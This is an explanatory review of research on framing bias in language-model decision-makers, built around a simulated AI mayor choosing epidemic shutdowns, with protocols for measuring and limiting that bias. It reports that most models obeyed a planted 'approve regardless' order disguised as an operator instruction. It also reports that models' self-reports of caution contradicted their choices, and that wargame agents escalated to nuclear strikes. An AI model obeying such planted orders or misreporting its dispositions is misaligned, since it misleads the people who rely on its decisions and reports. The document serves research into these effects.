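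Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used steering to test whether one internal direction controls both a model's stated attitude to risk and its choices. They tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured choices with two games from psychology, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward but risks a loss by going too far. For self-reports, they used two questionnaires, one about general personality and one about willingness to take risks. They considered a steering vector effective if its effect was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

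| What the vector was built from | Effective on choices | Effective on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker's personality | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Typical effect within the random range |
| Instructions for a game, such as "Take maximum risks" | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Personality descriptions changed what the models reported but largely not what they chose. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed later choices, with little effect on what the models reported. Only 7% of the vectors' effect carried over from one game to the other, so they didn't capture a general attitude to risk.

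When the researchers removed surface cues, such as task wording and answer format, from the game-instruction vectors, the vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices. This was no longer clearly larger than a random vector's effect, so game instructions no longer looked like an exception. Most of the loss came from removing cues about quantity, as in "Flip as many cards as possible". A bold instruction may therefore work partly because it mentions large amounts. Telling a mayor to "push hard" could have a different effect from saying "reopen every business", even if the council means the same thing by both.

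The directions that moved the models' self-reports were almost at right angles to those that moved their choices, so the researchers could combine them freely. When they pushed reports and choices in opposite directions, the two contradicted each other in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. An operator therefore learns little by asking a controller whether it is cautious.

These findings are evidence against the simplest version of imitation, in which a role changes a model's words and decisions together. They also make the persona tests by Bigelow and colleagues weaker evidence about decisions, because those tests resembled a questionnaire more than a game. But personality descriptions, even the Big Five ones, did change choices in the foraging game. The foraging study used a much larger model and put the descriptions in the prompt instead of injecting vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues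 report that their methods ranked in a similar order when they used prompts, but a low-ranked method can still have an effect. Their games also measured single decisions, so the results don't show what happens over a long run.

### What steering shows about cause

*A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection* covers a task closer to the mayor's job. Researchers injected vectors into a model while it decided on invented policy scenarios. Some vectors represented ethical concepts relevant to policymaking, and others represented irrelevant themes. The irrelevant concepts reversed decisions at least as often as the relevant ones. The framing of the policy affected the rate of reversals more than the kind of concept did.

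Steering results don't show that models normally base policy decisions on irrelevant ideas, because a strong enough push in many directions could disrupt a computation. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that the results of steering depend heavily on the strength chosen. A vector can also affect more than its label suggests. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering for sadness also affected anger. A "compassion" vector may therefore reverse a decision about housing for reasons unrelated to compassion. Researchers need at least a comparison with irrelevant or random vectors before they can name the concept as the cause.

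The audit also found that decisions formed mainly in the later layers, where ordinary prompts also seem to make the most difference. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images with different questions, such as what topic a text was about and what emotion it expressed. Changing the question changed the activations more in deeper layers. The largest component of this change was a shift that was the same for every text or image, as if the new question had added a steering vector. But applying only that shift at one layer recovered only part of the behavior that the new question produced. The researchers came closer with a transformation that also mixed the activations' dimensions.

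For the mayor, a constant shift would be a little like changing the threshold, because it would influence the decision equally every week, whatever the numbers. Mixing would be more like changing which numbers matter, as the attention explanation requires. The analogy is loose because later layers can turn a constant shift into different effects on different inputs. The experiment also changed the question, which is a much larger change than adding a sentence about caution.

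If adding a steering vector changes the decision while the prompt stays the same, that is good evidence that activations in that direction can affect the decision. It does not show that any ordinary prompt produces those activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered internal state exactly. The possible prompts are countable, while activations lie in a continuous space, so a steered activation has essentially no chance of exactly matching one that a prompt produces.

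Mishra and colleagues go further than the proof when they conclude that no prompt reproduces steered behavior. A prompt could come close to the steered state, or lead to the same shutdown level through a different internal process. But they are right to warn that a successful steering experiment is no substitute for a test with real prompts.

### When the rule already settles the answer

Changing a prompt's wording barely affects some decisions. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, had eight models decide loan applications, grade appeals and emergency-room priorities under written rules. In one case, an applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680. The prompt adds either a story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length. Across all the cases, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval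 −1.7 to 1.4). When the researchers changed a decisive fact, such as the credit score, the models gave the right new decision 82% of the time, so they weren't just repeating a fixed answer.

The result held when the prompt no longer told the models to ignore the stories. In the hardest version, Chun and Elkins also removed the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. Approvals rose by 2.4 points, which they call negligible because it is below their 3-point limit. But the interval runs from −1.1 to 5.8, so a modest effect remains possible.

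This is weaker evidence against framing effects than it first appears, because the story comes from the applicant, who has no authority to change the lending rules. A model that follows its operator's instructions should ignore the story. When the researchers put a one-line order to approve regardless before the description of the model's role, so that it appeared to come from the operator, approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, but the other seven models largely complied. Instruction following predicts this difference between an applicant's plea and an operator's order.

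The rules also reduce how much a frame can change a decision, because they can make the decision very one-sided. Suppose that a model would deny an application 99% of the time because the credit score is below a printed cutoff. This is a log odds of about 4.6. A frame that shifts the log odds by 1 towards approval would lower the chance of denial to 97%. The same shift would lower it from 50% to 27% if the decision were evenly balanced.

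Results from less settled cases are consistent with this but inconclusive. In three scenarios with ambiguous criteria, the emotional stories raised approvals by 2.3 points on average, and by 8.2 points in the one that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". Neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* reports much clearer shifts in moral dilemmas, where short cues in favour of one option moved choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average across five model families.

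Like those dilemmas, the mayor's job is open-ended, because the aims of limiting illness and economic harm don't determine a shutdown level. Chun and Elkins warn against extending their result to open-ended settings. Even a precise objective may not prevent wording from changing decisions. The second-price auctions and the school-choice procedure each had a single best action, yet a risk-averse prompt moved the models further from it. Neither task gave the models a rule that states the action directly, such as "deny below 680", so they had to work out the best action from the objective.

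Wording can also affect a decision made under an explicit rule if the model has to estimate the number that the rule refers to. When Kudum and colleagues gave AI code reviewers such a rule along with a heavier penalty for accepting faulty changes, the reviewers' estimates of the risk shifted slightly too. The loan cases avoided this problem because the prompt stated the credit score. A mayor told to shut the city if next week's cases will exceed 500 must first forecast the number of cases, so a frame that changed the forecast could change the decision even if the mayor followed the rule.

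## How to measure framing bias in a simulation

The code for the mayor simulation is public, so a reader could use it to run the comparison of neutral, conservative and aggressive prompts that the literature lacks. But it would be easy to compare prompts that differ in length as well as framing, to draw conclusions about caution in general from a single sentence, or to mistake chance variation in one simulated epidemic for the effect of a prompt. A careful protocol can avoid all of these errors with modest effort.

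### The state and the objective

The shared text, the allowed actions and the reply format have to stay the same under every frame. Even after Jennifer's personality and guiding principle are removed, the case figures need to be changed, because Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan give last week's cases as a daily average but each remembered week's cases as a single day's count. Using weekly totals for every figure, including the one for flu, would make them comparable.

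The prompt also has to state what the council wants, because otherwise the experiment can't separate bias from obedience. Suppose it gives a dollar cost for each infection and for each point of shutdown per week, sets the lowest expected total as the goal, and adds: "These costs already reflect the council's attitude to risk, and nothing else in this prompt changes them." If the mayor still closes more of the city under a conservative frame, the extra closure is framing bias. A second version without the costs would show the whole effect of the wording, including the part the council would regard as following instructions. The difference between the two effects is only a rough measure of obedience, since stated costs can also make a decision clearer and so harder for wording to change.

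### Several wordings of each frame

Each frame needs several wordings, perhaps six. Conservative ones might include "Be conservative: put avoiding infections first" and "Above all, don't let infections get out of hand". The frames should name infections because the simulation counts infections but not deaths. People who don't know the study's purpose can rate how strong each wording sounds, so that the experimenter can match the conservative and aggressive sets for strength.

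The wordings should also match in length and format, because format alone can have a large effect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. Changing that description from a paragraph to a bullet list lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The same change shifted the rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

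*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeated the experiment with paired seeds. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 88 points for the drop. Rewording the game's instructions, for example by calling the two choices "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", had a smaller effect of at most 19 points. A study that wrote its cautious prompt as a paragraph and its bold one as a bulleted list could therefore end up measuring the effect of the formatting.

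A prompt's length seems to matter less than its content, though the evidence comes from one model. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave models political personas and measured how far their answers moved on two 100-point scales. A 228-word persona with no ideology moved DeepSeek's answers by 3.9 points, while extreme partisan personas of about the same length moved them by 37.8 points on average.

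An experimenter can separate a frame's attitude from its target (infections or businesses) by crossing the two. Here are invented shutdown levels for the four combinations:

| | Target: fewer infections | Target: open businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 60% | 45% |
| Aggressive | 64% | 41% |

The conservative and aggressive frames both average 52.5%, while the frames about infections average 62% and those about businesses average 43%. The difference comes from the target, and boldness only makes the mayor pursue either target a little harder. If a study included only a conservative frame about infections and an aggressive one about businesses, it would compare 60% with 41%, and the 19-point gap would be wrongly attributed to caution.

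### Running the simulation

The numbers of wordings and runs below are a reasonable starting point for one version of the objective.

| Condition | Wordings | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral frame | 6 | 240 |
| Conservative frame | 6 | 240 |
| Aggressive frame | 6 | 240 |
| No system prompt | 1 | 40 |
| Fixed rule | none | 20 |
| Best rule found by search | none | 20 |

Each wording is run twice with each of the same 20 seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. In the mayor simulation, these draws set the daily noise in transmission, a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and determine which weeks the mayor remembers. Separate sequences for the two are safer, because an extra draw for one then doesn't change the other. The seed doesn't control the language model's replies, so measuring run-to-run variation requires the second run with each seed. Each run has 48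 weekly decisions, so the experiment needs about 36,500 short calls to the model in total. Crossing attitude with target would add two frames and 480 runs.

Without a system prompt, the model receives only the case figures, the allowed actions and the reply format. This condition measures the model's default posture. It is one of three possible baselines, so researchers have to report which one they used to calculate each shift.

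The fixed rule might be to shut 70% of the city whenever weekly cases exceed 500. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so it should give exactly the same result every time it runs on a given seed. If it doesn't, something besides the frame has changed. Another useful comparison is between the best rule and leaving the city open all year. If the two cost about the same, no frame can do much good in that epidemic, and we can learn little about the model from a small effect on costs.

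The experimenter should check that the model has understood each frame, for example by asking it which loss the prompt treats as most important. This question belongs in a separate call, because asking it during a run could change later decisions. The check tests only comprehension, since in the steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues a model's reports about its own caution were a poor guide to its choices. If a wording fails the check, it is best to publish the results both with and without it, because an experimenter who drops failed wordings after seeing the results, without reporting it, can choose which result to present.

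The log should contain every action in full and the final number of infections. In a simulated social network that Ye and colleagues also tested, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time under two formats of the same persona, but they aimed it at the same post only 55.1% of the time. A log of only action types would have recorded almost none of this change. For the mayor, the log should also include her forecast of cases with no shutdown. If an aggressive frame lowers that forecast, it has changed her estimate of the danger and not just her willingness to accept it.

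The experimenter should decide in advance how the program will handle unusable replies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, the program recorded a defection if it couldn't read a reply after one retry. That may have happened rarely, but a format that produced more unreadable replies would have looked less cooperative. Bućan and colleagues found that their program had been recording unreadable answers as neutral. When they left those answers out, no main result changed by more than 0.124 points. A mayor can't skip a week, so the program could retry once with the same text, then keep last week's shutdown level and flag the decision. Each frame's results should include a count of flagged weeks.

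### The average shift and the noise around it

The simplest measure is the mean shift from neutral. For $N$ seeds, it is

$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar a_{f,i} - \bar a_{0,i}\right)$$

Here $\bar a_{f,i}$ is the shutdown level under frame $f$ with seed $i$, averaged over weeks, wordings and repeats, and $\bar a_{0,i}$ is the same average under the neutral frame. The same formula works for infections or costs.

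Researchers should report the level a model reached as well as the size of the shift, because a large shift can mean that the model started far from the target, not that it follows prompts especially closely. In the political study, extreme right-wing economic personas moved the answers 52 points from the baseline, compared with 38 for extreme left-wing ones. Nearly all the models started on the left, so the right-wing personas had further to move them. Despite the larger shift, the right-wing personas left the answers 11 points from their target, while the left-wing personas left them 8 points from theirs.

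The second quantity compares the shift with run-to-run variation:

$$D_f = \frac{\Delta_f}{s_{\text{run}}}$$

The denominator $s_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs with the same wording and seed. Suppose a conservative frame raises the average shutdown by 6 points. If $s_{\text{run}}$ is 4, $D_f$ is 1.5, and a single conservative run has a higher shutdown than a single neutral run about 86% of the time (assuming normal distributions with equal variance). If $s_{\text{run}}$ is 12, $D_f$ is 0.5, and this happens only 64% of the time. More runs make the estimate of $\Delta_f$ more precise but don't make the frame's effect easier to notice in a single run.

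This noise can be large. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each. They divided the variation in the results into four parts with the model

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

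where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of language model $m$, $\beta_p$ is the effect of prompt $p$, $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is the effect of their particular combination, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is what varies from one reply $r$ to the next.

| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeated replies to one prompt | 11% | 34% |

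The rest came from combinations of model and prompt. Comparing idea counts from one reply per prompt would mostly have meant comparing noise. The contrast isn't surprising, since the prompts encouraged originality and didn't ask for more ideas, but it shows that one study can find both a strong and a weak prompt effect. The prompt's effects on the mayor's average shutdown and on total infections could differ in the same way.

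It also helps to decide in advance how small a shift is too small to matter, because with enough runs even a half-point change in shutdown would become statistically significant. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), a study of how rewording changes a model's stance, uses a scale from −1 to 1 and treats positions within 0.1 of neutral as practically neutral.

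### Whether the frame changes the response to danger

Two frames can have the same mean shift and very different effects. Suppose that an experimenter shows the mayor the same three situations under each frame and gets these invented shutdown levels:

| Weekly cases | Neutral | Frame A | Frame B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 50% |

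Both frames raise the average shutdown by 10 points. Frame A adds the same amount in every situation, while Frame B makes the mayor close more than under the neutral frame when there is little disease and less when there is a lot. Early in an outbreak, the epidemic shrinks only if the shutdown exceeds 62.5%. With 1,000 cases, it would therefore shrink under the neutral frame and Frame A but grow under Frame B, even though Frame B looks more cautious on average.

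The third quantity, the frame-by-state interaction, captures this difference. It is the coefficient $\beta_3$ in the regression

$$a = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 x + \beta_3 F x + \text{error}$$

where $a$ is the shutdown level, $F$ is 1 under the frame and 0 under neutral, and $x$ measures the danger, here as the base-10 logarithm of weekly cases. In the neutral column, the mayor adds 30 points of shutdown for every tenfold rise in cases. She also adds 30 under Frame A, so $\beta_3$ is 0, but she adds only 10 under Frame B, so $\beta_3$ is −20.

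An experimenter could add the frame and its interaction to the regression by Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan. In a full run, however, a mayor who shuts down early will rarely face 1,000 cases and will remember milder weeks. Other things being equal, the mayor in this simulation chose a lower shutdown level when she remembered weeks with more cases, as if she had become used to them. The cleanest test is therefore to save the weekly texts from some neutral and fixed-rule runs and give the model the same texts under every frame.

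That test can't replace the full simulation, because feedback can change the size of an effect. The switch from a paragraph to a bullet list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 points when two copies played each other. Part of the difference may come from both players having the changed prompt. For DeepSeek, though, the effect was about 9 points smaller between two copies than against the fixed opponents, so an experimenter can't predict the effect in a full run from isolated decisions.

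The saved texts should include plenty of close calls. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, explains why with a formula for how the form of a question changes a model's answer:

$$P_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The model's stance, $\theta$, is how strongly it favours one course of action over the other when it rates both on a scale. Framing susceptibility, $m$, is how far the form of the question shifts that stance, with the two paired forms shifting it in opposite directions. Decisiveness, $s$, is the width of the range over which the model goes from a firm no to a firm yes, so a small $s$ means a decisive model.

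Suppose two mayors decide each week whether to shut the schools. Both have an $m$ of 0.1, so the frames influence them equally. The table gives each mayor's chance of shutting the schools under the two frames.

| | Close call, $\theta = 0$ | Clear case, $\theta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive mayor, $s = 0.1$ | 73% or 27% | 99.8% or 98.2% |
| Hesitant mayor, $s = 0.5$ | 55% or 45% | 77% or 69% |

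The frame moves the decisive mayor by 46 points in the close call and the hesitant one by 10. In the clear case, it moves the decisive mayor by less than 2 points, so a test with only clear cases would make her look almost unaffected by the frame.

Huang found examples of this problem when testing ten models, in 23 configurations, on moral dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both had small average biases. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still hardly changed its answers, so it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fit suggests that two large biases, one towards the word "no" and one towards the first option, cancelled out. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the test couldn't measure its susceptibility precisely.

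These are biases towards answer words and positions, not attitudes to risk, but the formula also applies to any choice between acting and waiting. Even with a fixed $m$, a frame has a larger effect in close calls than in clear cases, and this would appear as an interaction in a simple regression on yes-or-no decisions. For such decisions it is better to fit the curve, with a separate $s$ for each frame. A change in the offset alone is like a change in the threshold, $c$, while a change in $s$ means the mayor responds more or less sharply to the danger.

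### What the shift costs

A shift can bring the mayor closer to a good policy or take her further from it. The fourth quantity, regret, is the extra cost compared with the best available policy:

$$R_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[C_i(\pi_f) - C_i(\pi^*)\right]$$

Here $C_i$ is the total cost of infections and shutdowns with seed $i$, $\pi_f$ is the mayor's policy under frame $f$, and $\pi^*$ is the best available policy.

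The mayor simulation doesn't come with an optimal policy, but a computer can search thousands of rules of the form "shut this much when cases exceed this number" without calling a language model. The search should use different seeds from the test. Otherwise the best rule may fit random ups and downs in the test epidemics that the mayor couldn't have predicted. If the mayor beats the rule, so that regret is negative, the search was too narrow.

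Suppose the best rule costs $100 million a year on average, and the mayor's policy costs $130 million under the neutral frame, $115 million under the conservative one and $170 million under the aggressive one. Her regret is $30 million, $15 million and $70 million, respectively. The conservative frame halves her regret compared with the neutral one, perhaps because her default is too slow to act. If the prompt stated the council's costs in full, this is still framing bias, even though it helps here. In a milder epidemic, the same extra caution could close businesses unnecessarily.

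### One sentence or a whole frame

Probably the commonest error in measuring these effects is to test one sentence thoroughly and then draw a conclusion about a whole class of prompts. Suppose that an experimenter runs one conservative sentence and one neutral sentence on 20 paired seeds. The shutdown rises by 6 points on average, and the standard deviation of the 20 differences is 10. The 95% confidence interval is

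$$6 \pm 2.09 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 1.3 \text{ to } 10.7$$

The interval excludes zero, so the experimenter announces that conservative prompts make the mayor more cautious. A colleague then tries two more conservative sentences, which give shifts of 11 and 1. The average of the three is still 6, and their standard deviation is 5. Treating the three sentences as a sample of conservative wordings gives

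$$6 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{3}} \approx -6.4 \text{ to } 18.4$$

(The multiplier comes from the $t$ distribution and is larger for smaller samples.) Both intervals are correct, but the first is about one text and the second is about the frame. An operator who plans to use exactly that sentence needs only the first. Anyone who wants to say what "conservative prompts" do needs the second, and extra seeds will hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the choice of words. Extra wordings will:

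| Number of wordings | 95% interval, if the mean stays at 6 and the standard deviation at 5 |
|---|---|
| 3 | −6.4 to 18.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 to 11.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 to 9.6 |

The neutral frame also needs several wordings. If it has only one, that wording's quirks affect every shift measured against it, and the spread between conservative wordings won't reveal them. Even ten wordings by one author may vary less than the prompts that real operators write, and the interval would then still be too narrow.

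Running 800 simulated epidemics under one prompt sentence tests only that sentence. Linguists and psychologists call the mistake of generalising from it to other wordings the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark described in 1973. A prominent recent example involves GSM-Symbolic, a test made from 100 school maths problems with 50 variants of each. Its creators reported that 25 models generally did worse on the variants and concluded that the models weren't really reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalysed 20 of the models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between the original problems. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change, and about half of those cases were explained by the variants containing larger numbers than the originals. The other 12 models may still have done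 slightly worse, because 100 problems are too few to rule out a small effect, and 5,000 questions built from them carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated questions.

The error is easy to make with language models because it takes little effort to collect many replies. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, warns that repeated replies to one prompt aren't like answers from different people, and that counting them as such makes confidence intervals too narrow. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), which uses model agents to simulate human experiments, notes that ordinary methods could shrink an interval to almost nothing, so it repeats the whole procedure 20 times with resampled personas and regions. An experimenter with the mayor could resample wordings and seeds in the same way, or fit a statistical model that treats both as random samples.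 *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes short R code for such a model. Huang made more than 1.35 million calls but based the confidence intervals on at most 18 dilemmas, because repeating calls about the same dilemmas doesn't increase the number of dilemmas sampled.

Because model replies cost little, researchers can also easily test many comparisons and report only the ones that worked. In their first paper, Ye and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.2 agents more recommended posts made them interact more with like-minded agents, while how often agents were active made no significant difference. In their second paper, they paired the seeds and corrected for the number of comparisons, and found that the effect of recommended posts was close to zero while the effect of activity was clear. Other changes between the two studies may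 have contributed. The very large effect of persona format hardly changed, so listing planned comparisons and correcting for their number matters most for smaller effects.

### Why a share of variance can mislead

Some studies report how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the prompt. Bućan and colleagues gave seven models 12 political personas and a baseline, with 70 questions and ten repeats, for 63,700 answers. They calculated these shares of the variance:

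| | Economic questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Persona and model in combination | 8.4% | 5.1% |

The researchers acknowledge that the persona's share is high partly because they chose personas that cover the whole political range. They also cite an audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, in which the model's share was more than 90%. The persona's high share is therefore not enough to conclude that the prompt matters far more than the choice of model.

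An invented example shows why such figures can disagree. Suppose one model's average shutdown is 5 points above the overall mean and another's is 5 points below, while an aggressive and a conservative frame move both models by 10 points in opposite directions. Ignoring noise, the variance is $10^2 = 100$ from the frame and $5^2 = 25$ from the model, so the frame's share is 80%. If milder frames move the same models by only 2 points, the variances are 4 and 25, and the frame's share falls to 14%. A shift in percentage points at least keeps its meaning when researchers add a more extreme prompt.

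The combined row's share is larger than the model's own share on both kinds of question, so the models differed more in how they responded to personas than in where they started. Testing a frame on one model therefore gives an experimenter little basis for predicting its effect on another.

Any share of variance also needs a comparison with data that contain no real effect, because the calculation can return a positive number by chance. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model, and how much is the instrument?* (2026), which studies preferences measured with different questionnaires, repeats the calculation on synthetic data in which the questionnaire has no effect. In the mayor experiment, a simpler check is to split the six neutral wordings into two groups of three, treat the groups as different frames, and calculate the same quantities. There are ten ways to make that split. If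 the fake frames often differ by 5 or 6 points, a 6-point shift under the conservative frame is no evidence that caution has an effect.

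## How to limit framing bias

A council has to be able to set its mayor's attitude to risk. If she chose the same shutdown level whatever her prompt contained, she would have no framing bias, but the council couldn't instruct her either. The aim is a controller that responds to the preference its operator states and to nothing else in the wording. Here are invented shutdown levels for three mayors who face the same case figures:

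| Mayor | Infections cost $500 each | Same cost, bolder wording | Infections cost $2,000 each, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Suggestible | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| Well calibrated | 50% | 50% | 65% |

A rigid controller and a well-calibrated one can both pass a test that varies only the wording of the prompt. A remedy that makes decisions more consistent may therefore just have made the controller less responsive to instructions, and most studies of remedies don't check for this.

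### Costs in place of adjectives

The cheapest remedy is to delete the adjective and state what mistakes cost. Suppose the mayor has to decide whether to tighten restrictions before a possible surge. Tightening needlessly costs $2 million, and failing to tighten before a surge costs $18 million. If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, tightening is the cheaper choice on average when the chance of a surge is at least

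$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}} = \frac{2}{2+18} = 10\%$$

A council that cares more about staying open might set the cost of needless tightening at $6 million, which raises the cutoff to 25%. The instruction "be aggressive" could mean a cutoff of 15%, 25% or 60%.

Verbal labels also lose detail. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) simulates a financial market in which one set of trading agents receives a phrase instead of a numerical risk aversion between 0.04 and 0.12. Agents at 0.089 and 0.103 both get the "conservative" description, while an agent at 0.087 gets the "balanced" one.

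Stating the costs doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on 200 cases, such as a student who might drop out. In one version, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1%. The study varied the costs and presented the same costs in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase or a bet. When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Three of the six models cut this to between 5% and 8% when they worked through the payoffs first. A prompt with explicit costs should therefore let the model work through them before it decides, especially if the model is small.

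The models were also bad at detecting missing costs. In a further test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of similar length in half the cases. Without training or a chance to reason, the models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. An operator who forgets to state the cost of a shutdown can't count on the controller to flag the omission.

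Giving a model a sensible-sounding role is a poor substitute for giving it numbers. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) replaced a pharmacist persona with an economics professor, because some research suggests that economists are less susceptible to framing. Only one of four models, GPT-4o Mini, behaved as expected, and DeepSeek-V3 became more susceptible with the economist persona.

Asking the model to be objective may make its decisions less stable. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts of duty to stress particular values, time horizons or vivid details, while keeping the facts. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters changed their decisions in 22% to 32% of cases, and in 51% to 53% when they were also told to evaluate objectively. Two unrelated answers to a two-way choice would differ about half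 the time, so the instruction may have made the decisions nearly arbitrary rather than more sensitive to framing. Even without the instruction, ordinary paraphrases changed 11% to 23% of decisions, so much of the original instability wasn't specific to framing either.

### Putting the question both ways

A controller can also compare the answers it gives when the same question is framed in opposite ways. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) describes a method of this kind for social stereotypes, where a model may respond differently to "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". The model answers the original question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for treating both versions consistently, and uses the guideline to revise its first answer.

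The researchers measure the problem as framing disparity:

$$FD = \text{Bias}(P^+) - \text{Bias}(P^-)$$

Here $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the positively and negatively worded questions. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, the method reduced the size of the disparity by 92% and the bias by 93%, on average across eight small models.

Those figures probably exaggerate what the method could do for a mayor. Lim and colleagues used the BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, so the correct reply is always "Unknown". A model that gave this reply every time would have zero bias and zero disparity. The mayor can't do the equivalent, because she has to set some shutdown level. On a set of open-ended prompts, scored by the rate of harmful replies, Llama 3.1 8B's disparity fell by less than half, from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

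Asking the model to reconsider isn't enough. When Llama revised its answers without a guideline or a reworded question, its average bias on gender fell from 4.8 to 0.3 because the positive and negative biases largely cancelled out, but the disparity grew from 3.9 to 5.1. With the full method, the disparity was 2.5.

The method takes four model calls per decision, which is a small burden for a mayor who decides once a week but a large one for a trader who decides every minute. It also works only for equivalent wordings, such as "70% of shops close" and "30% of shops stay open". Reversing "Accept more infections to keep businesses open" would change the preference, and a controller that looked for a compromise between the original and reversed instructions would be ignoring the council.

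Averaging many replies to one prompt doesn't solve framing bias, because the same frame affects every reply. In the study by Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, averaging led to more infections unless the prompt also explained how epidemics work.

### De-escalation in a wargame

The best-known attempt to correct a model's posture with simple changes comes from military simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation had its own history and goals and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five of the 2023 models tested showed some escalation, including arms races and, in rare cases, nuclear attacks. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues urged caution about using such agents in military or diplomatic decisions.

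In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied that users could control much of this escalation without technical skill. They repeated the version of the game with no initial conflict, using Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed either the temperature or a few lines of the prompt, and ran each variant ten times. In the game, peaceful actions lower a nation's escalation score by up to 2 points, while a nuclear strike adds 60.

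| Change | Mean escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Private planning to balance goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Private reflection on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The additions were shorter than 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800 words. With the de-escalation text, the nations launched no nuclear strikes. Escalation still rose over the game, reaching 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 with the unchanged prompt.

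The de-escalation text is a conservative frame. It made the model more cautious by default, which is useful to an operator who wants caution, but it didn't make the model less sensitive to wording. If anything, the change shows how sensitive the model was. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

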